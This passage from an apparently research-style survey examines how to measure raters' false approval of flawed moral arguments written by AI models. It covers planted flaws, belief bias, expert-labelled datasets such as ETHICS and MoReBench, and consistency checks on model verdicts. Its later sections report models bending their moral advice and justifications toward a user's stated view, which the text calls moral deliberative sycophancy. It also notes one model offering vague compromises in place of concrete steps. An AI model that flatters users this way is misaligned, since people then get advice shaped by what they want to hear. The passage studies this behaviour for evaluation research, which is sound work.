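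A test with planted flaws could overstate how well raters notice errors if the flaws also change an argument's length. Dropping a premise, for example, makes the argument a sentence shorter. If the clean arguments all have three premises and the flawed ones have two, a rater can get a perfect score by counting premises. A researcher can prevent this by adding a harmless sentence to the flawed version, or by including some clean arguments that need only two premises.

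### When raters like the verdict

Raters may excuse a bad argument because they agree with its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) summarizes a classic 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, in which people tended to judge that believable conclusions followed from the premises and that unbelievable ones didn't. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) argues that belief bias is to be expected from online workers, who earn more per hour if they work quickly.

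Political arguments produce the same pattern. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, gave liberals and conservatives syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) that supported one side or the other. In one study, participants judged 73% of 16 syllogisms correctly, but each side was better at finding flaws in the other side's arguments. According to *When Political Ideology Undermines Logical Reasoning*, a summary from the psychology society SPSP, agreement with the conclusion explained the bias entirely.

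The nearest experiment on a moral question concerns abortion. According to a summary in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, Čavojová and colleagues gave 36 syllogisms to 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, most of them students, and told them to assume the premises were true. Participants had trouble rejecting invalid arguments that fit their views and accepting valid ones that didn't. The digest describes the effect as modest, but it was larger among students with a background in logic, so choosing raters who have studied logic may not help.

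No published study appears to have planted flaws in moral arguments written by an AI system and measured how often people approve the flawed arguments. The syllogism experiments show that people miss planted flaws on moral and political topics, but a three-line syllogism is very different from several paragraphs of sympathetic advice. *Logical ability and motivational mechanisms in argument evaluation*, a study of 138 people, found that the bias was stronger for informal arguments than for formal ones. False approval of ordinary moral advice may therefore be more common than the syllogism results suggest.

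A researcher can measure the bias by asking raters for their own verdict beforehand, then planting the same flaws in arguments for both verdicts. Suppose raters approve 60% of flawed arguments for the verdict they agree with and 20% of flawed arguments for the one they oppose. If the arguments are split evenly between the two verdicts, the false positive rate is 40%. But a model that tells users what they want to hear will mostly argue for the verdict they already hold, so its false positive rate will be closer to 60%.

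Because a flawed argument can have a correct conclusion, researchers should also ask raters separately whether the conclusion follows and whether they agree with it. Asking whether it follows makes the error clear, but also prompts raters to look for it. People who give one overall rating, as they often do when supplying data for preference training, don't get this prompt and probably miss more errors.

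A rater who never misses a bad inference could still approve every argument whose only error is a mistaken moral premise, so even perfect performance on planted flaws would not rule out frequent false approval.

### Errors that are hard to plant

Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a trained model produces. An experimenter inserts a flaw without knowing whether raters will catch it, whereas preference training reinforces arguments like those raters have already approved, including any with errors they missed. It is not yet known whether people who catch planted errors also catch those a model has learned.

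The equation for the approval rate shows how much the estimated share of clean arguments depends on whether raters approve the model's own flawed arguments as often as those with planted flaws. Suppose raters approve 80% of clean arguments, 30% of those with planted flaws, and 64% of a model's ordinary outputs. If the first two rates also hold for the ordinary outputs, then $(64-30)/(80-30)$, or 68%, of those outputs are clean. But if raters approve 60% of the model's own flawed arguments because its mistakes are subtler, the figure is $(64-60)/(80-60)$, or 20%. Researchers can't determine which estimate is right from the planted flaws alone.

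Raters in an experiment may also be unusually alert. Nahar and colleagues introduced participants to logical fallacies and then put one in every second comment, a rate they acknowledge is probably higher than in everyday life. A researcher could plant flaws in only one argument in twenty, but would then need ten times as many ratings to collect the same number on flawed arguments.

A rater can reject an argument without finding its flaw. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one side's arguments contained a bias. Only 30% identified the biased side, and only 11% identified the type of bias. Asking raters to mark the faulty sentence would separate those who saw the problem from those who disliked the conclusion or guessed, but it would again encourage them to look harder than usual.

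Omissions are harder, because calling one an error can mean taking a side in the original moral dispute. If the researcher deletes the father's fear of strangers from an argument about the care home, some experts will think this changes the verdict and others won't. She can partly avoid the dispute by judging the argument against its own stated aim. An argument presented as weighing every harm to the father is flawed if it leaves out one that the case describes, though this doesn't settle how much the missing harm should count.

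One-sidedness is easy to plant in an argument but hard to score as an error. *Myside bias*, an online description of this research, outlines a task in which people grade four paragraphs about abortion, two that give both sides and two that give only one. In *Myside bias in thinking about abortion* (1995), college students evaluated notes that other, imaginary students had made for a class discussion. Most gave better marks to notes with all the arguments on one side, even when they opposed that side. They may have thought that good notes should make a strong case. A lawyer's brief should be one-sided, but advice to a woman deciding about her father usually shouldn't be, so a researcher has to tell raters the argument's purpose before counting their approval as a mistake.

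## Expert agreement: using cases and criteria on which informed judges concur

A researcher who plants a flaw in an argument still doesn't know whether the argument's verdict is right. To label verdicts, she needs moral questions whose answers nobody seriously doubts, and there are many. For example, a teacher shouldn't let students cheat on a test, and someone who finds a wallet shouldn't keep the cash. If a rater approves a model's argument that the finder may keep the cash, few people would object to calling that a false approval.

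Agreement can also help with contested cases. Experts who reach opposite verdicts about the care home would probably agree that a competent answer must address the promise, the danger at home, what the father wants now and whether a nurse could look after him. An answer that never mentions the promise is badly reasoned whichever verdict it reaches, so the researcher can measure false approval by counting the raters who approve it.

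The best argument for this approach is that answer keys in other fields also rest on agreement, including the one for Wen and colleagues' reading task. If agreement among careful readers can settle a question about a short story, agreement among careful moral judges should be able to settle a moral question about a stolen wallet. The comparison isn't perfect, because we can show a reader who disagrees a line in the story but can only give someone who disagrees about the wallet more moral reasons, though this difference hardly matters in practice for the wallet.

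### Collecting settled verdicts

The best-known collection of settled cases is ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Most came from workers paid to do small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For the short commonsense cases, a worker wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't. Other workers then labeled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives agreement by four of five workers as an example of the threshold.

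Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They also assumed ordinary circumstances, so breaking into a building counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it.

Many of the examples come in sets that differ by only a few words. If someone asks you to walk their dog, "the dog had a walk half an hour ago" is a reasonable excuse, but "the neighbors don't walk their dog" is not. A researcher could have a model defend both excuses in the same style and compare how often raters approve each defense.

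Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, used GPT-4 to write 1,142 scenarios and hired annotators to judge whether one of two actions was clearly preferable. They kept the 687 scenarios that a majority found unambiguous. They also collected 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, which can't serve as an answer key.

None of these annotators had to know any ethics, so their labels record popular agreement. Agreement among experts is better evidence if the experts have considered the strongest objections and started from rival theories. When a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on well-being, and a Kantian, who judges them by principles of duty, condemn the same act, a shared theory can't explain their agreement, though a shared culture still might.

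Professional codes of ethics could supply some expert verdicts. Medical codes generally forbid a doctor to tell a patient's wife about his diagnosis without his permission, but a rater who has never thought about confidentiality might accept the argument that her worry justifies telling her. Cases like this are especially useful because the experts agree and ordinary raters may not. However, a profession may adopt a rule for legal reasons or to keep the public's trust, so breaking the rule is not always morally wrong.

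### Majorities on a forum

Many more verdicts come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. According to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), posts per year grew from 234 in 2014 to 134,915 in 2020.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) contains 32,766 stories from an online forum and 626,714 judgments of them. Voters could blame the person telling the story, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. One man shut his door on a salesman after saying he wasn't interested, and all seven voters took his side. Many other stories divided the voters. Lourie and colleagues estimated that even a system given the exact split of opinion on every story would reach an F1 score of only about 0.71 out of 1, because it couldn't predict how particular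 people had voted.

The median story had eight votes, which is too few to show what the forum thinks about a divisive case. Suppose 60% of users would blame the author and 40% would blame the other person. If eight randomly chosen users vote, there is a 17% chance that most of them blame the other person and a 23% chance of a tie.

For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues used only forum posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. This filter removes most of the noise but none of the forum's biases. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* cites research in which male and older posters were more likely to receive negative judgments. They may have behaved worse, or voters may have judged them more harshly, and collecting more votes wouldn't reveal which.

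Lourie and colleagues describe their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge to be right rather than what is right. Treating forum majorities as gold labels goes beyond that purpose. If a researcher labels a 60–40 majority as correct, she counts every rater who sides with the other 40% as giving a "false approval", so she is measuring disagreement with the forum. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) warns that majority labels can hide minority views, and treats disagreement about moral scenarios as meaningful rather than as annotator error.

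### Why easy cases can mislead

The cases with the most reliable labels are often the least informative about raters. If a model argues that a carer may steal from a confused patient, nearly everyone will reject the conclusion however good the argument is, so raters might approve only 2% of such answers.

Suppose only one in ten wrong answers people meet in practice concerns a question this easy. If the same raters approve 2% of wrong answers to easy questions and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones, their overall false positive rate is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 50$, or about 45%. If they approve 10% of wrong answers to hard questions, it is about 9%. A researcher who tests them only on easy cases measures 2% either way.

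Filtering for consensus makes this worse. If a researcher keeps a case only when at least 95% of people reject the wrong verdict, similar people who see that verdict without any argument will approve it about 5% of the time or less. Their low false positive rate comes from how the researcher chose the cases rather than from careful reading.

A researcher can measure how much a model's argument changes the approval rate for a wrong verdict. One group of raters sees only the verdict, and another also sees the argument for it. If 5% of the first group and 25% of the second approve, the argument raised false approval by 20 percentage points. This design tests whether arguments can lead people to abandon a judgment they would otherwise have got right. It can't show how often people approve wrong answers when they have no firm opinion, which is probably the usual situation of someone asking for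 advice.

### When the labels are wrong

Some verdicts that experts agree on may be mistaken. Suppose that raters approve 20% of wrong verdicts and 80% of right ones, and that a tenth of the verdicts experts label wrong are actually right. Out of 1,000 verdicts labeled wrong, raters would approve 180 of the 900 that are wrong and 80 of the 100 that are right. The measured false positive rate would be 26%, although the true rate is 20%.

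In general, if $\varepsilon$ is the share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken, $F$ the true false positive rate and $T$ the approval rate for right verdicts, the measured rate is

$$F_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon T = F + \varepsilon(T-F)$$

The error is $\varepsilon$ times the raters' discrimination, so it is largest for the best raters. Perfect raters, who approve every right verdict and no wrong ones, would have a measured false positive rate of 10%.

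If a tenth of the verdicts labeled right are also wrong, the measured approval rate for right verdicts falls from 80% to 74%. Measured discrimination is then 48 points rather than the true 60. Both sets of mistaken labels make the raters look worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones than they are.

A researcher who knew $\varepsilon$ could correct for it, but finding it would require the gold labels she lacks. With $T$ at 80%, a measured rate of 26% is compatible with a true rate of 26% if no labels are mistaken and 12.5% if a fifth are. Mistaken labels distort comparisons less. If a tenth of the labels are mistaken and preference training raises the true rate from 20% to 40% without changing $T$ or the labels, the measured rate rises from 26% to 44%, an increase of 18 points instead of 20.

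Little evidence shows how large $\varepsilon$ is in practice. When Hendrycks and colleagues had ten Indian workers relabel each short commonsense case in their test set, the majority matched the original label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches. The 6.1% mismatch rate also can't be used to estimate moral error, because both groups of labelers could have made the same mistake.

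Shared mistakes are a more serious problem than the 26% example suggests, because that example assumes raters usually recognize a right verdict even when the labelers missed it. If raters and labelers have the same prejudice, they will approve the same wrong verdicts, and the researcher will record those false approvals as correct decisions, which will make her results look excellent.

### Agreeing on what an answer must consider

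Checking a model's verdict against one that experts agree on also doesn't test the model's argument. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may reach an acceptable verdict by matching patterns in its training data and then fail on an unfamiliar case. They add that an assistant that isn't sure which action is right can still help someone deliberate if it supplies the relevant considerations.

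Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to list those considerations in *MoReBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios with 23,018 criteria for judging answers to them. In about 59% of the scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to decide for itself. In one scenario, a climber on a Himalayan expedition shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the leader must choose whether to continue toward the summit, where the team could collect valuable medical data.

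The researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had doctorates. More than four-fifths came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and weighted each from −3 (a serious fault) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list and could edit it, and the research team then checked it.

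A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. According to Chiu and colleagues, an answer gains points for meeting desirable criteria and avoiding faults, in proportion to their weights. For example, suppose a rubric has desirable criteria weighted 3, 2 and 1 and a fault weighted −2. An answer that meets the criteria weighted 3 and 1 and avoids the fault earns 6 of 8 points, or 75%.

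Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025, mainly on their thinking traces, the text a model produces before its final answer.

| Type of criterion | Share of all criteria | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear process: systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logical process: explaining how considerations bear on one another | 24.2% | 47.9% |
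| Helpful outcome: clarifying the available actions | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Harmless outcome: avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

The text of *MoReBench* gives 41.5% for logical process and 77.5% for harmless outcomes, but these figures don't match the averages of its individual model scores. In a summary of the paper for the data company Scale, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) conclude that developers have trained models to follow safety rules without making them reason soundly about morality.

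Part of the gap between 81.1% and 47.9% may come from what the criteria require. An answer can avoid harmful advice by recommending very little, but it has to discuss a trade-off to explain it. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 82.5% of the harmless-outcome criteria but only 32.3% of the helpful-outcome ones, and Chiu and colleagues found that it often proposed a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. The traces are also an imperfect guide to what raters approve, because users mostly judge final answers and the available traces for closed models such as GPT-5 tend to be summaries.

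The most important test here was whether the criteria favor one verdict over another. Six experts wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 cases, deliberately varying the quality, and five other experts wrote high-quality essays for the opposite conclusions. Better essays scored higher, while good essays for opposite conclusions scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55, not a statistically significant difference). With only 30 cases, the test could have missed a bias of several points, but the result supports the claim that people can agree on criteria without agreeing on a verdict.

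A score of 0.53 is harder to interpret because the paper's text describes a scale from 0 to 100, but its printed formula counts an unmet criterion as −1 instead of 0. If the scores follow the text, good expert essays satisfied just over half of the weighted criteria, roughly as many as the models' traces did. If the scores follow the formula, the essays satisfied about three-quarters.

Chiu and colleagues did not ask ordinary raters to approve or reject answers. To measure false approval with their rubrics, a researcher would also need a rule for when an answer counts as badly reasoned. Counting every answer that misses a critically important criterion may be too strict, because an average rubric has seven or eight such criteria. An answer with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would meet them all less than half the time.

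### Are the criteria too demanding?

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that models score low on MoReBench more because of the task and the wording of the rubrics than because of their abilities. The experts had listed considerations, while the models had written open-ended analyses. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too, and used MoReBench's own AI judge to check how much of the experts' content the models' rubrics covered.

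On 100 cases, rubrics written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6 to 89.0% of the human content, compared with 68.2 to 71.9% for the same models' open-ended answers. The models therefore seem able to list many considerations that they leave out when giving advice. But rubrics written by four small models captured nearly as much, 81.2 to 86.2%. Either this ability is very common among language models or a long list of considerations makes it easy to satisfy the judge.

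Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the human criteria against MoReBench's instructions, which require a criterion to describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 rewrote those that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together the two models changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

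This shows how much a label of "badly reasoned" can depend on wording. If a researcher had set the passing score at 80, the average answer would have failed before the rewrite and passed afterward. A rater's approval of that answer would then have changed from a false approval to a correct one.

It is harder to say which version of the criteria is better. Some of the original ones combined several requirements or required a point to be made in a particular way, and Zhu and Lazar are right that a good answer could fail them. But a more general criterion is also easier for a bad answer to pass. The obvious test is to score the experts' deliberately weak and strong essays with the new criteria and see whether the gap in scores remains. Zhu and Lazar report no such test, and language models both checked and rewrote the criteria. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that rubrics can't establish whether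 an argument is logically valid; planted flaws are more useful for that.

Neither paper measures how far experts agree on the criteria themselves. In MoReBench, the second expert edited a list that the first had written, and people tend to accept a reasonable draft. Agreement between the benchmark's experts was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), but this was agreement on whether an answer met a given criterion, not on whether the criterion belonged on the list. A stronger design would have several experts write lists independently and would keep only the considerations that most of them included.

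### How stable are expert judgments?

Using expert agreement as a gold label assumes that experts respond to the morally relevant features of a case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by showing professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. In both scenarios of one pair, a runaway train car will kill five people unless someone intervenes. The intervention in "Switch" is to divert the car onto a track where it will kill one person, and in "Push" it is to push one person into the car's path.

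The order of the scenarios affected the philosophers' judgments, though it shouldn't have. Those who saw Switch first were less likely to rate the two acts as equivalent than those who saw Push first, and 54% of them did so. The order also affected which principles they endorsed later. The doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect, was accepted by 62% of those who saw Switch first but fewer than half of those who saw Push first. A researcher who used the majority view to label the doctrine as right or wrong would have got opposite labels from the two groups.

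The order effects were about as large for philosophers as for everyone else. This was a problem for the "expertise defense". Its supporters had argued that biases found in laypeople tell us little about trained philosophers, and that critics needed to test the experts themselves (*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous).

Defenders could still reply that the philosophers had answered too quickly, lacked expertise in these particular problems or had no settled opinion about them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested all three replies in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait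 15 seconds before answering. They also tested framing by describing the same outcomes as either the number of people who would be saved or the number who would die.

Philosophers were no less affected by order or framing than the other academics. A fifteen-second delay for reflection didn't reduce the effects, and neither did familiarity with the problems, a previously stable opinion or self-reported expertise on the issues. The delay was very short, so the study doesn't rule out that an afternoon of discussion would help. But the results on familiarity and expertise are difficult to dismiss.

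Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the expertise defense works only if philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's, not just different. In their experiment, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman summarize it, philosophers showed an actor-observer bias (judging an act differently depending on who performs it) about as large as other people's but in the opposite direction.

These findings undermine expert majorities on hard cases much more than expert consensus on easy ones. A filter requiring four in five experts to agree would have excluded the doctrine of double effect whichever scenario came first, since it had 62% support in one order and only a minority in the other. In the 2012 study, order also affected judgments of Switch more than judgments of Push, so the size of the problem varies from case to case. A researcher can check for order effects by randomizing the order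 and keeping only the labels that experts agree on in every order. If all the experts see the cases in the same order, a shared bias could make them look more unanimous than they are.

The evidence for philosophers' expertise is stronger for evaluating arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on math problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better than comparison groups at assessing arguments and evidence. Philosophers may therefore be more reliable judges of what an answer has overlooked than of whether someone should pull the switch in a trolley problem.

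## Consistency: checking whether verdicts survive a change of wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman showed that philosophers' judgments about moral scenarios changed with the order of the scenarios. This revealed a problem with the judgments without settling whether anyone should divert the train car. Consistency checks apply the same idea to language models. Suppose a model says that a daughter may move her father into a care home, then says that she may not when someone describes the same facts in different words. At least one verdict must be wrong. We can tell this without a gold label or a panel of experts, although the contradiction doesn't show which verdict is wrong.

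The argument for checking consistency is strong, and it applies to contested cases, which tests of expert agreement mostly leave out. Consistency checks can also expose flaws in models that do well on settled cases. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which language models scored at "superhuman" levels on ethics datasets, yet researchers could flip the models' verdicts with simple rewordings that kept the moral content.

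### From chess and bail to moral verdicts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned the idea into a general method for testing AI models whose answers nobody can verify. The paper presents the method as a form of metamorphic testing, an older technique in which programmers run software on several related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be.

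A researcher starts with a relation $P$ between questions and a relation $Q$ between answers, chosen so that whenever $P$ holds, $Q$ must hold for the true answers. A model $f$ is consistent if

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

A team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever happens at the tournament. For moral verdicts, the equivalent rule could be that if two descriptions are of the same case, the verdicts on them must be the same.

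Fluri and colleagues tried the method on chess, forecasting and law. The legal tests are the closest to ethics, because competent judges often disagree about the right decision. In one, a small language model predicted whether 500 cases involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers had GPT-3.5 paraphrase one fact in each case and checked by hand that the meaning hadn't changed. When they chose the fact at random, the prediction rarely flipped, and only if the original prediction was borderline. When they chose the fact the model had weighted most heavily, half of the "no violation" predictions became "violation", while only 7% flipped the other way. Testing a handful of random paraphrases can therefore make a model look much more stable than it is.

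The other legal test compared suspects who differed only in their criminal records. GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to each of 1,560 suspects, and then to versions of the same suspect with a better or worse record. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the original suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record. Someone who saw only one of those decisions might find it reasonable.

A researcher could test moral verdicts in the same way. If a model's verdict is that the daughter may break her promise because her father sometimes forgets to eat, the verdict should stay the same when he also leaves the gas on.

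### How many errors a contradiction reveals

Suppose a researcher writes ten equivalent descriptions of the care home case, and the model answers "permissible" to seven and "impermissible" to three. If moving the father is permissible, three answers are wrong. If it isn't, seven are. At least three answers are therefore wrong, although the researcher can't tell whether they are the three or among the seven. With $n$ wordings and $k$ answers of "permissible",

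$$\text{share of wrong answers} \ge \frac{\min(k,\, n-k)}{n}$$

This bound depends on the assumptions that exactly one of the verdicts is right and that the wordings are equivalent in every morally relevant respect. People who think a dilemma can have several defensible answers will dispute the first assumption.

It is hard to guarantee that two descriptions of a case are morally equivalent. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features of a case that are known to shift people's judgments, including how emotionally salient it is and how closely the people in it are related. Changing "her father" to "an elderly relative", for example, may weaken an obligation. Deciding whether two descriptions are equivalent therefore requires a moral judgment, though usually an easier one than the original question does.

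The bound never exceeds 50% and can be far below the true error rate. A model that gives the wrong verdict for all ten wordings has a bound of zero, the same as a model that is right every time.

Many studies use only two versions of each case. If the verdict flips between them, exactly one of the two answers is wrong; otherwise, both are right or both are wrong. If the verdict flips in a share $d$ of the cases, the error rate therefore lies between $d/2$ and $1-d/2$. For example, a model that flips in 20% of cases could be wrong in 10% to 90% of its answers.

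Language models often repeat the same errors on factual questions, where researchers can check the answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) collected ten answers to each of a set of questions that models had got wrong with high confidence. For 68.4% of the errors, models that had been through post-training (the stage that includes preference training) gave the same invented name or thing each time. The test didn't reword the questions, and moral errors may behave differently. But a model that keeps inventing the same fact would probably also repeat a moral verdict that rests on it.

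A model can also avoid contradicting itself by never giving a verdict, for example by answering "it depends on your values" to all ten descriptions. Researchers should therefore report how often the model gives a verdict.

### Varying the order and the user's opinion

Tennant and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested consistency in simulated conversations. They took 200 short dilemmas from MoReBench, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face. Each dilemma came with one reason for an action and one against it. A scripted user described the situation, gave both reasons and then asked, "So what do I do?"

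The script varied which reason came first and whether the user gave both in one message or spread them over two. In some versions the user stated a view about what to do, changed the subject (to the weather, for example), or added a new fact relevant to the decision. Running every combination on four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro) produced 48,000 conversations. An AI judge scored the final advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

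Tennant and colleagues compare a model whose verdict depends on such details to one that answers 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5. Anyone can see from the two answers that something has gone wrong, without reading the model's reasoning.

Reversing the order of the two reasons switched the advice between recommending and not recommending the action in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Presenting the reasons in two messages instead of one changed the advice in 10 to 24%. The models tended to give more weight to whichever reason came last, although the average effect was statistically significant only when the reasons came in separate messages.

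The arithmetic analogy is less convincing when considerations arrive in separate messages. Addition gives the same result in either order, but a person who raises a reason after hearing advice may be showing that the reason matters to her. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that later considerations could be an attempt to persuade the model. A model that responds to this may be too deferential, which is a different kind of mistake from being unable to add.

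If every change of advice were a true contradiction, a 22% flip rate would mean that at least 11% of the answers were wrong. But some of the changes may be small. The judge gave 0.25 to advice to do part of the action, such as reporting a problem privately but not publicly, and −0.25 to advice to leave part of it undone, so two nearly identical recommendations could have scores on opposite sides of zero. The judge also made some mistakes, matching human raters' exact scores in 86% of a validation sample.

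When the user stated a view, GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models moved toward it by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on a scale spanning two points. On individual cases, the shift could be as large as 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no statistically significant shift.

The justifications also seemed to change, which Tennant and colleagues call moral deliberative sycophancy. An AI judge looked for passages that rationalized the user's preferred choice, such as a suggestion to see a conventional job as a "patron" of one's art rather than as giving up. These passages were more common when the user had stated a view, especially in the next reply, and in the models whose verdicts moved most.

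The evidence here is weaker than for the verdicts. The judge also found much of this language when the user hadn't stated a view, and the analysis didn't match each justification to the view it supposedly flattered. But if the pattern is real, raters who read one answer at a time will probably miss it.

Tennant and colleagues also checked whether the models changed their advice when they should. Relevant new facts moved the advice by up to 0.66 points on the everyday dilemmas, while irrelevant remarks had almost no effect. Without this control, a model that ignored the details of a case would get the best score. Claude Opus 4.6, the model least affected by the user's opinion, was also the least responsive to new facts. On the AI-agent dilemmas, a new reason in favor of the action moved its advice by only 0.15 points on average. A consistency check can't determine whether that is admirable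 firmness or stubbornness.

### Separating wording from chance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different verdicts when asked the same question twice. Suppose a model answers "permissible" 70% of the time however the question is worded. Two of its answers will disagree $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$, or 42%, of the time. A researcher who compared answers to different wordings and saw the verdict change 42% of the time might conclude that the model was extremely sensitive to wording, even though the wording had no effect.

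The bound on errors still holds in this example, because at least one of two contradictory verdicts is wrong, whatever caused the contradiction. But the remedy depends on the cause. A developer can reduce random variation by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. This won't help if the model reliably gives one verdict to people who write formally and another to people who don't.

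The remedy is to measure how often verdicts change when the wording stays the same. Fluri and colleagues did this for their forecasting test by asking the same question four times, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large inconsistencies. Tennant and colleagues ran each version of a conversation only once, at the model's most predictable setting. They note that some randomness remains and that cost kept them from doing more runs. Chance alone wouldn't consistently shift verdicts toward the reason that came last, so at least part of the order effect is real, but we can't tell how much of the 13 to 22% the order effect explains.

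van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, did measure the noise. They took 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one in 11 ways. Four other models then judged who was at fault: the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

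Superficial rewrites, such as adding a sentence about the weather or removing a minor one, changed 7.5% of verdicts. When the researchers ran the original posts three times, the verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases. They conclude that the effect of superficial rewrites is largely within the range of random variation.

That comparison makes the noise look larger than it is. The 8.3% counts a case if any of three answers differs from the others. The 7.5% compares a single answer with the majority verdict from three runs of the original. Suppose a model has two possible verdicts on a case and gives the less common one 10% of the time. Three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a single new answer will differ from the majority of three only about 12% of the time. In general, if $q$ is the probability of the less common verdict, the chance that three runs disagree is $3q(1-q)$, and the chance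 that a fresh answer differs from their majority is

$$q(1-q)\,\bigl(1 + 4q(1-q)\bigr)$$

The second figure is always between one-third and two-thirds of the first. Applying this range to the published figures gives a rough estimate of how often a new answer to the original post would have differed from the earlier one.

| Model | Verdicts changed by surface edits | Three runs not unanimous | Estimated noise in a single new answer |
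|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| All four | 7.5% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

Surface edits therefore probably changed some verdicts, at least for three of the models. But the effect is small, and removing a sentence can occasionally remove something relevant.

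Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and turning it into an ordinary first-person dilemma, without the forum's jargon, changed 21.3%. The average was 24.3%, far more than chance would explain. However, the rewrites may not be fully equivalent to the original stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the viewpoint can subtly alter how responsible someone seems or how clear their intentions are.

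Persuasion cues, short additions such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" or "They've done this kind of thing before", changed 10.8% of verdicts. Some of these cues are evidence, so changing a verdict in response isn't always a mistake, but others are harder to defend. In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one in the original story, but three blamed him when he added "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

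Changing the instructions also changed verdicts. On unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives the model) changed 22.5%. Giving the models the post without instructions changed 55%, more than any of the rewrites did, but that figure is less certain because another model had to infer a verdict from each free-form answer. A consistency score therefore depends on how the model is questioned as well as on the model itself.

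The flips were concentrated in hard cases. Across all the rewrites, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that only the other person was at fault. In 42% of the flips, the answer to the narrator's question stayed the same, because the model changed only its judgment of the other person.

### Thinking before answering

Newer models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might make their verdicts steadier. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with this feature on and off (or at its lowest setting, for one of them). Each model answered 100 moral questions three times in each mode.

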